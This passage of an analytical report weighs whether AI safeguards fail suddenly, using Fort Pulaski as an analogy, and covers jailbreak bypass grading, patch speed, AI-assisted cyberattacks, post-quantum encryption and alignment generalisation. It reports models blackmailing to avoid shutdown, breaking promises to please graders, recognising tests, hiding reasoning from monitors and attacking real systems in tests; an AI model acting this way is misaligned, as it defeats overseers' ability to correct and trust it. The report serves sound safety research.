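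Officials seem to have been concerned instead with what a later bypass might release. One told Axios, in remarks that Nolan repeats, that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that the first bypass produced ordinary results, because it is still a sign that another is possible.

The first section of this report multiplied the attack success rate *a* by the harm per success *h*. To get the harm that a bypass adds, we also have to subtract *h*₀, the harm the same attacker could do with tools already available:

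added harm per attempt = *a* × (*h* − *h*₀),

or zero if *h*₀ is larger than *h*. The table uses invented numbers.

| Bypass | *a* | *h* | *h*₀ | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works often but gives nothing new | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Works rarely but gives something new | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| The same rare bypass, after other tools catch up | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A test that counted only successes would rate the first bypass ninety times worse than the second. Anthropic argued that Amazon's discovery belonged in the first row, while officials feared something that belonged in the second.

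After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (no consequence) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up four scores, which measure how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find out about it.

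Capability gain counts for more than the other scores because a zero on it ends the grading at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would have received that grade. The rule exists because blocking something attackers can get elsewhere barely slows them down, but takes a useful tool away from defenders, who also need to find flaws to fix them.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have ranked as severe. The same jailbreak would rank as CJS-0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

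The scale is a sensible way to decide which bypass to fix first, but a poor measure of overall danger. In the last row of the table, the bypass adds no harm only because attackers can now do 1,000 units of harm without it. If all developers grade their failures against what their rivals' models will do, they could all report mild failures in a year when attacks became much worse.

A second difficulty is that graders can score only what they have seen. A bypass may look harmless because people have tried it only on easy tasks. The draft helps by letting graders raise a level when they think the sums understate the risk, and by never letting them lower it. This probably would not have prevented the dispute in June, since the government was worried about bypasses that nobody had found yet. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the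 settlement "a fragile truce".

### What a patch cannot reach

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours and return it with a new classifier because customers reach the model through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Nobody can withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or add a new classifier to them. Those copies don't become more capable by themselves, though people can build better tools around them. Companies can also lose some control of closed models when resellers pass on access without permission.

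A patch also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Someone who got a working exploit out of a model on Wednesday still has it after the developer blocks the bypass on Friday. Anthropic now keeps business customers' traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to look for attacks it missed. It can't take back the exploit, but the records may help it identify the attacker and warn the victim.

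The value of a fast repair depends on how many successful attacks it takes to cause the harm. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a day and one in 1,000 succeeds. If a repair takes ten days, they can expect two successes in that time, and the chance of none is about 14 per cent. A one-day repair raises that chance to 82 per cent. For stolen passwords this would be an excellent result. If a single success could lead to an epidemic, an 18 per cent chance of at least one is far too high, and the safeguard must already work on the first day.

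### Protection outside the model

Defenders can also protect the target of an attack. A well-maintained network is harder to break into whichever AI model the attacker uses, including one that no developer can patch.

Some researchers, who expect AI to change the economy over decades as electricity did, want resilience of this kind to be the main approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, because they need to test it, retrain people and rearrange their work. If so, even sudden gains in AI's abilities will affect the world more slowly, and institutions will have time to adapt. These researchers also think that drastic restrictions on AI would do harm if it turns out to be an ordinary technology. Resilience is safer, because better-defended hospitals and power grids are worth having either way.

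Another reason to favour outside protection is that a model often can't determine what a request is for. Breaking into a network is a crime for a thief but a routine service for a security firm hired by the owner. Anthropic concedes in its draft that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The network's owner has this information, which is usually unavailable to the classifier.

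Evidence from autumn 2026 gives this view some support. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks it had seen since September by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent framework, Artex, which reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission.

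None of the weaknesses the agents exploited was new. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

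This finding is encouraging but covers less than it seems to. The NCSC can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it is most likely to miss the quiet ones. Attackers also have no reason to use anything clever while simple methods work, so the record is weak evidence of what they would do against well-defended targets. The success of these attacks means that many organisations had not followed years-old advice. The agency's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed.

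If institutions take decades to change how they work, their defences will be delayed as much as the benefits of AI. Hospitals and banks test new tools carefully because their mistakes have serious consequences. Criminals lose little if an attack fails, and they took up these frameworks within months.

### When attacks outpace repair

In the earlier model of damage and repair, a defence survives only while its owners can mend it faster than attackers damage it. AI may now be letting attackers damage software faster than its owners can mend it. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC who co-wrote its November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC analysts had forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws in systems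 whose owners had not installed the fixes.

Defenders also add to the work when they look for flaws to fix. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, another of the agency's technology chiefs, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI uncovers many old flaws in a short time and everyone has to install the updates quickly.

A short wave of updates could leave systems exposed long after it ends. Suppose an organisation normally receives 100 updates a month and can test and install 150. If a wave brings 300 a month for three months, the organisation ends up with a backlog of 450. Once arrivals return to normal, it can clear only 50 of these a month, so catching up takes another nine months. During that time, attackers can study the published fixes to find the flaws in systems that haven't been patched.

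If old software contains a limited number of flaws, attackers could well have less to work with once today's AI models have found most of them and owners have installed the fixes. But each better model may find deeper flaws in the same code, and people keep writing more code. In the longer run, according to Futurescot, the NCSC hopes to use AI agents for defence too, with some searching a network for weaknesses while others detect and contain attacks as they happen. The title of another post the agency published in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests that it did not expect to deal only with familiar weaknesses for long.

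Anthropic can protect every user of a model at once by training a better classifier, whereas millions of organisations may have to install a fix to ordinary software. It has also set up a programme for researchers to report bypasses and is forming a team to watch for them around the clock. Even so, the AI Security Institute made initial progress against Fable 5's safeguards within hours and extended it over two more days. If a hostile group had worked at that pace and told nobody, Anthropic would not have started on a repair.

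### An early switch in encryption

Owners who can't count on repairing a defence quickly may do better to replace it before it fails. The largest attempt to do this, the replacement of current encryption, began before anyone was worried about AI. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. No such computer exists yet, and most organisations had planned to spend several years switching.

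On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both are therefore bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner.

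Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's advice the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

This is the third kind of sudden failure described at the start of the report, in which people discover a weakness that was there all along. The companies say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Unusually, the replacement was already finished. Engineers had prepared it for quantum computers, and it happens to avoid the weaknesses that AI found. The nearest equivalent in AI safeguards is probably Anthropic's decision to block most biology requests to Fable 5 when the company was no longer certain that a narrower filter was enough.

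It is too early to say whether the switch will come in time. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. The two companies reached these results independently within months of each other, so a third group may not be far behind. Both companies point out that American labs are not the only ones.

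Some of the damage may already be beyond repair. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*), presumably to read them when they can. A diplomatic cable sent this year that must stay secret until 2036 depends on the old encryption for all ten years, even if every government computer switches next summer. The agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so its buyers may be choosing a brittle defence.

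The new standards could also need replacing. Several of them rely on the mathematics of lattices, and Johnson reports that separate research Anthropic had just published on lattices found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough for anyone to stop using them. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on "agility, not faith in any single algorithm". Agility here means building systems so that engineers can swap one encryption method for another without rebuilding everything around it.

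## Whether alignment training survives a capability jump

Classifiers, access limits and patches restrict what people can do with a model. Alignment training is meant to shape the model's own aims, so that it behaves well even when nothing prevents it from behaving badly. Developers train models on examples of good conduct and on written principles, and reward them for behaving as intended. If this training stopped working just as a model became far more capable, the other safeguards would have to contain a model that was working against them.

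Some researchers expect exactly this. Their argument needs no outside attacker, and it is the strongest case for sudden failure in AI.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the moment of failure a "sharp left turn". He expects that some AI will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would mostly not have been trained specifically for the tasks it performs most skilfully, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for rocket engineering.

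Soares thinks abilities spread this widely because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares good thinking to an "attractor well", which a system slides into from many starting points.

The second premise is that nothing similar pulls an AI towards the right goals. In *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that an AI's false beliefs get corrected because its predictions fail, but a wrong goal doesn't get corrected this way. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand evolution, they didn't adopt passing on their genes as their goal. They kept enjoying food and sex, and invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

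Greater ability may also give a model reasons to abandon its trained restraint. Soares imagines a company that successfully trains its AIs to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. Then one AI becomes far more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because avoiding wishful thinking helps with almost any goal. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because the AI can now work out that it won't achieve much once switched off, and can deceive people about this.

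Yudkowsky argues that developers can't let a dangerously capable AI cause a catastrophe and then correct it, so they have to train and test where mistakes are survivable and hope the results hold where they aren't. He expects some problems to appear only in the dangerous setting, since a model that can't overpower its operators never has to choose whether to do so.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If goals generalised as well as abilities do, a jump would be harmless, and if ability rose slowly enough, developers might see the goals going wrong in time. The evidence for the second premise is also thin, since it comes mostly from the single case of human evolution. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI.

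The argument is also hard to test. Soares expects weak models to do well on many measures of alignment, so their good results do little to change his mind. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. This view is coherent, but if both sides expect the same results from today's models, those results can't do much to support either side. Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, but he can't say in advance what they are. He admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late.

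### Whether failures would show early

Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepts that developers must succeed on the first try once a mistake would be fatal. But he expects weaker systems to show related failures beforehand, which researchers can study by ordinary trial and error. He worries more that nothing will force companies to solve the problem before they build something more capable.

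The attacks that Claude models made on real systems during cybersecurity tests fit both parts of this view. Anthropic blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both in the system cards of earlier models, but the attacks still happened.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the failures that matter most may not show early. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hand-picked example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between what users wanted and what an automated grader wanted. The model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users.

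Early warnings may also become harder to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Christiano's reply holds only if weaker systems fail first and somebody can see them failing, and the second condition is getting harder to meet.

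In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak disputes the idea of a capability jump. He expects AI to improve continuously, with no particular moment when it becomes superhuman, so each generation of models would be only a slightly harder test of existing methods.

Soares responds to arguments of this kind by arguing that a continuous process can still produce a sharp bend. Natural selection never stopped or restarted, yet it produced humans, who soon outdid every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He lists the usual answers: natural selection wasn't optimising intelligently, humans may not have been so far above the trend, and the decisive invention may have been culture. He doesn't argue against them in that essay. The point about culture seems good, because an AI would compete with people who already have thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which no animal had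 when humans appeared.

But Barak's reply also has a weakness, because small steps help only if developers learn from each one before taking the next, and AI companies are releasing models faster than before.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, sets Soares's case beside the opposite one, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. One reason to believe the opposite case is that a model can learn from text what people want long before it can bring it about. Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI has and how closely people supervise it, and he ends up mostly pessimistic. A model's knowledge of what people want is more useful when they check its work at every step. It is less reassuring when the model works alone for months, because the model might have that knowledge without having the goal of acting on it.

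### New situations and new abilities

A direct test would be to train a model to behave well, make it far more capable without repeating that training, and then check whether it still behaves well. Most experiments instead keep the model's ability roughly fixed and change the situation.

More capable models get into new situations. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced much of Claude's misbehaviour to training in which nearly all the examples of good behaviour were conversations without tools. That training was enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but it carried over badly when Claude began to act for itself. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had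 a name other than Claude.

But a jump also changes what a model can do in a familiar situation. Suppose a model has learned not to tamper with a company's logs. It may have learned that tampering is wrong, or only that people who tamper get caught. Both lessons produce the same behaviour in every test until the model can tamper unnoticed. Testing the same model on financial records instead of logs might not show which lesson it learned either.

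### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training that would work beyond the cases it covered. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three kinds of temptation: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Without extra training, the model gave in 22 per cent of the time. The table shows what different training did. (A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one.)

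| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1% |
| Examples of advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

In the extra training for the last row, a user described a difficult choice, such as whether to get round a rule for a good cause, and the model gave careful advice. The model never faced a temptation itself. This training worked as well as the best direct training, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles (its "constitution").

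More importantly, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, while the model trained to give advice did best of those compared. Direct training can therefore mislead a developer who relies on the test, because the score improves but the underlying problem remains. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. In situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

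Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a grader rewards the good ones. But this training rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced what the documents taught. Training for ability might not, so the result is weak evidence that good behaviour would survive a rise in ability.

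These results are evidence that trained behaviour can spread beyond its examples, but they don't show what happens when a model gains new options. Anthropic has used the methods on every model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it trained each of those models afresh. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

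*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of scale. AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for a developer who repeats alignment training with every new model. But Soares's concern is that a model that has already had the training will stop being aligned as it becomes more capable, and the study did not test this. Size is also only a rough guide to ability.

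Another experiment shows that training examples alone do not fully determine a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. This supports Soares's claim that the same good conduct is compatible with many goals. It also gives developers a way to influence which goal a model learns, something evolution did not have.

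In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was judging from experience and gave no failure rate. The judgement is compatible with the earlier results, which included both failures and successes. But it suggests that poor generalisation was still not rare, even at the company that had found some methods that generalise.

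### Learning to please the grader

A more specific danger is that reinforcement learning may teach a model to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its developers intend. Both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguished between them by changing models' beliefs about what the grader would reward.

The researchers used four snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one style of code and company leaders who favoured another, while a second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents said the grader favoured, both were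 seeking reward.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not just become more easily swayed by documents in general.

The researchers then used documents about honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

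| Snapshot of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty mostly disappeared when a single belief changed. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent would miss this and might conclude that further training had made the model more honest. A second test, on falsifying reports, produced a similar pattern.

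Of these studies, this one comes closest to a test across levels of capability, because it follows one model through training meant to make it more capable. However, the snapshots had no safety training, so the study can't show whether such training would survive. It shows what reinforcement learning can do without safety training, and a released model might behave differently.

The effect also varies between models. On one choice of coding style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 percentage points and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by 2. Versions that had learned to cheat on tests favoured it by 86 and 15 points respectively. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so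 it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Models from other developers show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader without mentioning it. They also cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders. If that holds widely, greater awareness could weaken alignment training even if the training itself doesn't change.

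### Why more training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the basic mechanism with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to earn more reward, even if the grading criteria don't include it. The paper confirms this in a very simple system, a table of possible answers whose probabilities change with reward. A trait can't spread if no answer shows it at the start.

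As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that in 10 per cent of its answers a model tries to guess what the grader wants. These answers earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.5. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the odds of guessing rise by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 in each round. Guessing reaches half of all answers after about 12 rounds and 90 per cent after about 24.

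Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced during a tenth of the training if there are ten environments, but only a thousandth if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them.

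This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training made good behaviour generalise better. Both can be right, because varied training favours whichever general strategy earns more reward. Doing what developers intend can be that strategy if graders reward it, but when graders make mistakes, pleasing them earns more.

Even rare grading mistakes could matter over a long training run. Suppose graders are wrong on 2 per cent of tasks, where a reward-seeker earns 1 and a well-meaning model earns nothing, and both average 0.5 on the rest. The reward-seeker then averages 0.51 overall and the well-meaning model 0.49. In the simplified model, reward-seeking would grow from 10 per cent of answers to half in about 55 rounds. Real training is much more complicated, and developers can correct graders or add training that pushes the other way. Kutasov and colleagues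 don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. They think fully aligning a frontier model will also require rewards that agree with the constitution.

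## Where the artillery comparison breaks

A model may learn to do something close to pleasing the people who inspect it, which Fort Pulaski's wall could not do. The comparison between forts and safeguards therefore fails in at least one place, but this matters only if the difference affects the conclusion.

### How to judge an analogy

In an argument by analogy, we infer that two things alike in some ways are alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a 1785 example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. He noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think the planets might have living creatures too.

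When two things are compared, philosophers call their shared features the positive analogy, their known differences the negative analogy, and the features of the first that the second may or may not share the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* credits this distinction to Mary Hesse's work on scientific models in the 1960s, though the terms go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The conclusion of an argument by analogy always comes from the neutral analogy, so it can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bohr's early model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

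Counting similarities is a poor way to test an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so this added similarity weakens the case for life there.

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, describes a better test. In the case we reason from, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature we want to infer, and there must be no known difference that would break this connection in the second case. Hesse required the connection to be causal, but Bartha also accepts others, such as a strong statistical one. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that it shared a thirteenth, attraction to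 pointed metal. He ended with "Let the experiment be made" because he knew of no cause linking the twelve to the thirteenth.

Franklin needed only to show that his idea deserved a test, and a loose analogy can do that. Concluding from the forts that AI safeguards *will* fail suddenly requires a much closer analogy.

### The link that has to carry over

Pulaski fell quickly because its wall had a fixed design limit, each shot added to the damage, and the garrison could not make repairs under fire. Where a garrison could make repairs, as at Fort McAllister, heavy bombardment achieved little. The table compares Pulaski with a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, and with an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

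| | Fort Pulaski | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit? | Yes | Only until the next update | Yes |
| Does damage build up? | Yes, in the wall | No, though attackers learn | No, though attackers learn |
| Can the defender repair it? | Not under fire | Yes, after finding the weakness | No |

The comparison is weakest on cumulative damage. Each shot at Pulaski loosened brick and made the next one more effective, but a failed jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, but attempt 1,001 is no more likely to work than the first. Attackers do accumulate knowledge, but a developer may be able to make much of it useless by retraining a classifier.

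A hosted model therefore lacks most of the connection that led to Pulaski's fall. A universal jailbreak can still make it fail suddenly, without damage building up first, but the fort is not evidence of how likely that is. Downloaded models and the inability argument are more like the fort.

### An inert wall and an active model

A jump in capability is more dangerous for AI safeguards than it was for forts, because a model is both the thing that needs guarding and a possible adversary. Rifled guns raised only the chance of a breach. If a new generation of models doubles attackers' success rate and triples the harm from each success, the expected harm rises sixfold.

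Tests of a model are also less informative than tests of brick, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Its developer could then overestimate the safety margin and discover the mistake only when the model does harm.

### Who gains from better guns

Rifled guns didn't help builders strengthen brick forts, but better AI models can help developers train classifiers and find weaknesses before release, which makes sudden failure less likely. On the capability-gap curve, the attack success rate stays the same if attacker and target improve at the same pace.

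Heavier guns did help forts against ships, though, so the contrast with the forts is less sharp than it seems. In an 1862 letter to Congress, printed in *Series III Volume II*, the Army's engineers compared the costs. The ironclad *Monitor* cost about $285,000 and carried two 11-inch guns. A 15-inch gun on shore cost about $7,500, and another $12,500 would protect it thoroughly, with iron plates if necessary. At $20,000 each, fourteen of these guns cost slightly less than one *Monitor*. Gillmore also wanted to use revolving turrets like the *Monitor*'s on shore, so that a gun could fire in any direction instead of covering only a sixth of a circle, as it did in a casemate.

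The same progress in artillery helped defenders against a fleet but helped attackers on land. AI developers normally have their best models before outside attackers do, an advantage that Pulaski's garrison lacked. They have to use some of that lead for defence, though, and it helps less if the new model is itself the adversary. A downloaded model, like a brick wall, does not benefit from later progress unless somebody builds new protection around it.

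### Damage that nobody sees

At Pulaski, the defenders knew more about the damage than most of the attackers did. With AI, the attacker often knows more, because they have the model's answer and can see that the jailbreak worked, while the developer may not know that anything has happened.

A developer can't start fixing a bypass until somebody notices it. Suppose the developer's monitors catch 2 per cent of successful uses, so that on average they first catch the bypass on its fiftieth use. Attackers who use it ten times a day would then have about five days before they are noticed, while an attacker who uses it once a week would have nearly a year. Gillmore could not have avoided notice by attacking slowly, because opening a breach takes sustained fire at one part of a wall.

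This difference makes failure more likely to seem sudden to outsiders, because a weakness can come to light long after attackers began to exploit it. It also removes much of the advantage of being able to repair a model.

### Copies and speed

A developer can patch every hosted copy of a model at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas the Army would have had to armour each fort separately. But the copies also share every flaw, so a jailbreak that works on one will usually work on the others the same day. An army that needed eight weeks to prepare each siege would have taken more than six years to breach forty forts one after another, giving the last garrisons plenty of time to pile up sand for protection.

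Copying therefore speeds up both failure and recovery. The faster recovery is worth little if the first few successes do irreversible harm.

The slowness of sieges helped protect the forts. In their letter, the engineers assumed that a relieving army would arrive before an enemy could prepare breaching batteries. They wrote that the preparations at Pulaski had taken "many weeks, if not several months". AI safeguards have much less protection of this kind. An expert may need many hours to find a jailbreak, but the result is often just text. Once somebody posts it, others can be using it within hours, though some jailbreaks take skill to apply. This makes sudden failure much more likely, especially for open-weight models.

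### One siege among many

Even if safeguards matched Pulaski in every respect, we couldn't infer from one fort how often defences collapse suddenly. Pulaski is a popular example because it fell so dramatically. Suppose 1,000 defences in history faced a greatly improved weapon. A writer looking for a dramatic collapse could find one whether half of them collapsed or only 1 per cent, since even 1 per cent would leave ten to choose from.

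The Army's engineers chose different examples, mostly from the Peninsular War. At San Sebastián in 1813, twenty guns firing from 600 or 700 yards opened a breach of about 100 feet in three days. The assault failed, and the town held out for more than five weeks after the breach. At the third siege of Badajoz, according to *Series III Volume II*, the garrison protected the lower part of one wall during the siege by building a bank of earth in front of it. The attackers still opened more than 500 feet of breaches, but their assaults on these failed, and they took the town by climbing the walls elsewhere. The engineers had their own reasons for choosing these examples, but the examples still show that a breach doesn't always end a siege.

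They also described how engineers began to screen castle walls with earth once cannon could break them, and changed the rules for doing so as guns and gunpowder improved. After some three centuries of these adjustments, the French rule was to cover any masonry that a land battery could see from about three-quarters of a mile, or 1,320 yards. Gillmore's breaching guns were at least 1,650 yards from Pulaski, more than 300 yards beyond that distance, so even this rule would have left the fort's walls unscreened.

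Pulaski was probably not an outlier among masonry forts. Rifled guns on land cracked Fort Macon's walls in a day and destroyed most of Fort Sumter's firepower in a week. But these cases all involve bare masonry under one kind of attack, so they are weak evidence about defences in general.

### Whether attack and defence stay in balance

People disagree about how often new technology changes the balance between attack and defence, and some think it rarely does. They point out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the population killed in war has risen and fallen since 1400 with little long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

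One explanation is that attackers usually have something to defend too. A country that invades another must then defend the territory it captures, and hackers need secure computers of their own. A better weapon may therefore both help and threaten the same people. On this view, anyone who predicts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence has to explain why AI would differ from earlier technologies.

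Critics reply that these records don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Deaths in war depend heavily on how much people will sacrifice before they give up. The internet looks safe partly because people put valuable things online only once they can protect them. In encryption, the balance clearly shifted a long way towards defence, since codebreakers could read important enemy messages in the Second World War, but defenders had the advantage for decades afterwards. The records also have a selection effect, because a civilisation that a new weapon had destroyed would not be around to study them.

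The critics' best point is that one side could conquer another during a temporary imbalance, and the losers would gain nothing when the balance later returned. An AI acting against people might also have less to defend than a human attacker, since a pathogen that kills humans does not harm computers.

The long-run stability of the balance between attack and defence is a good reason to doubt that every advance brings a general collapse of defences, but we can't infer from it that a particular safeguard will hold. The balance depends on who is attacking whom, and where. Rifled guns overturned it between the batteries on Tybee Island and Fort Pulaski, but not between the fort and the fleet offshore. The autumn 2026 rise in attacks by people using AI agents may be another local change, but it is too recent for us to know whether defenders will catch up.

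### Revisiting sites and materials

The forts do show why it is useful to ask what threat a defence's builders had in mind and whether that threat is still the one that matters. Gillmore judged Battery Wagner this way. He thought it was well placed if one accepted the Confederates' mistaken belief that holding it would keep Sumter safe.

His advice on existing forts covered both their sites and their materials. In *Series I Volume XXVIII* he judged that the new artillery called for changes "mostly those of detail and not of principle". But engineers would probably no longer choose the same sites for some forts, and the Army might need extra works at places it could once have safely left to an enemy. The Confederates had abandoned one such place, Tybee, without trying to hold it.

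He expected that the Army would have to cover some exposed masonry with earth or iron. In his book he added that a sand front would usually be better than bare masonry for a new battery with a single row of guns, except on cramped sites such as Sumter's.

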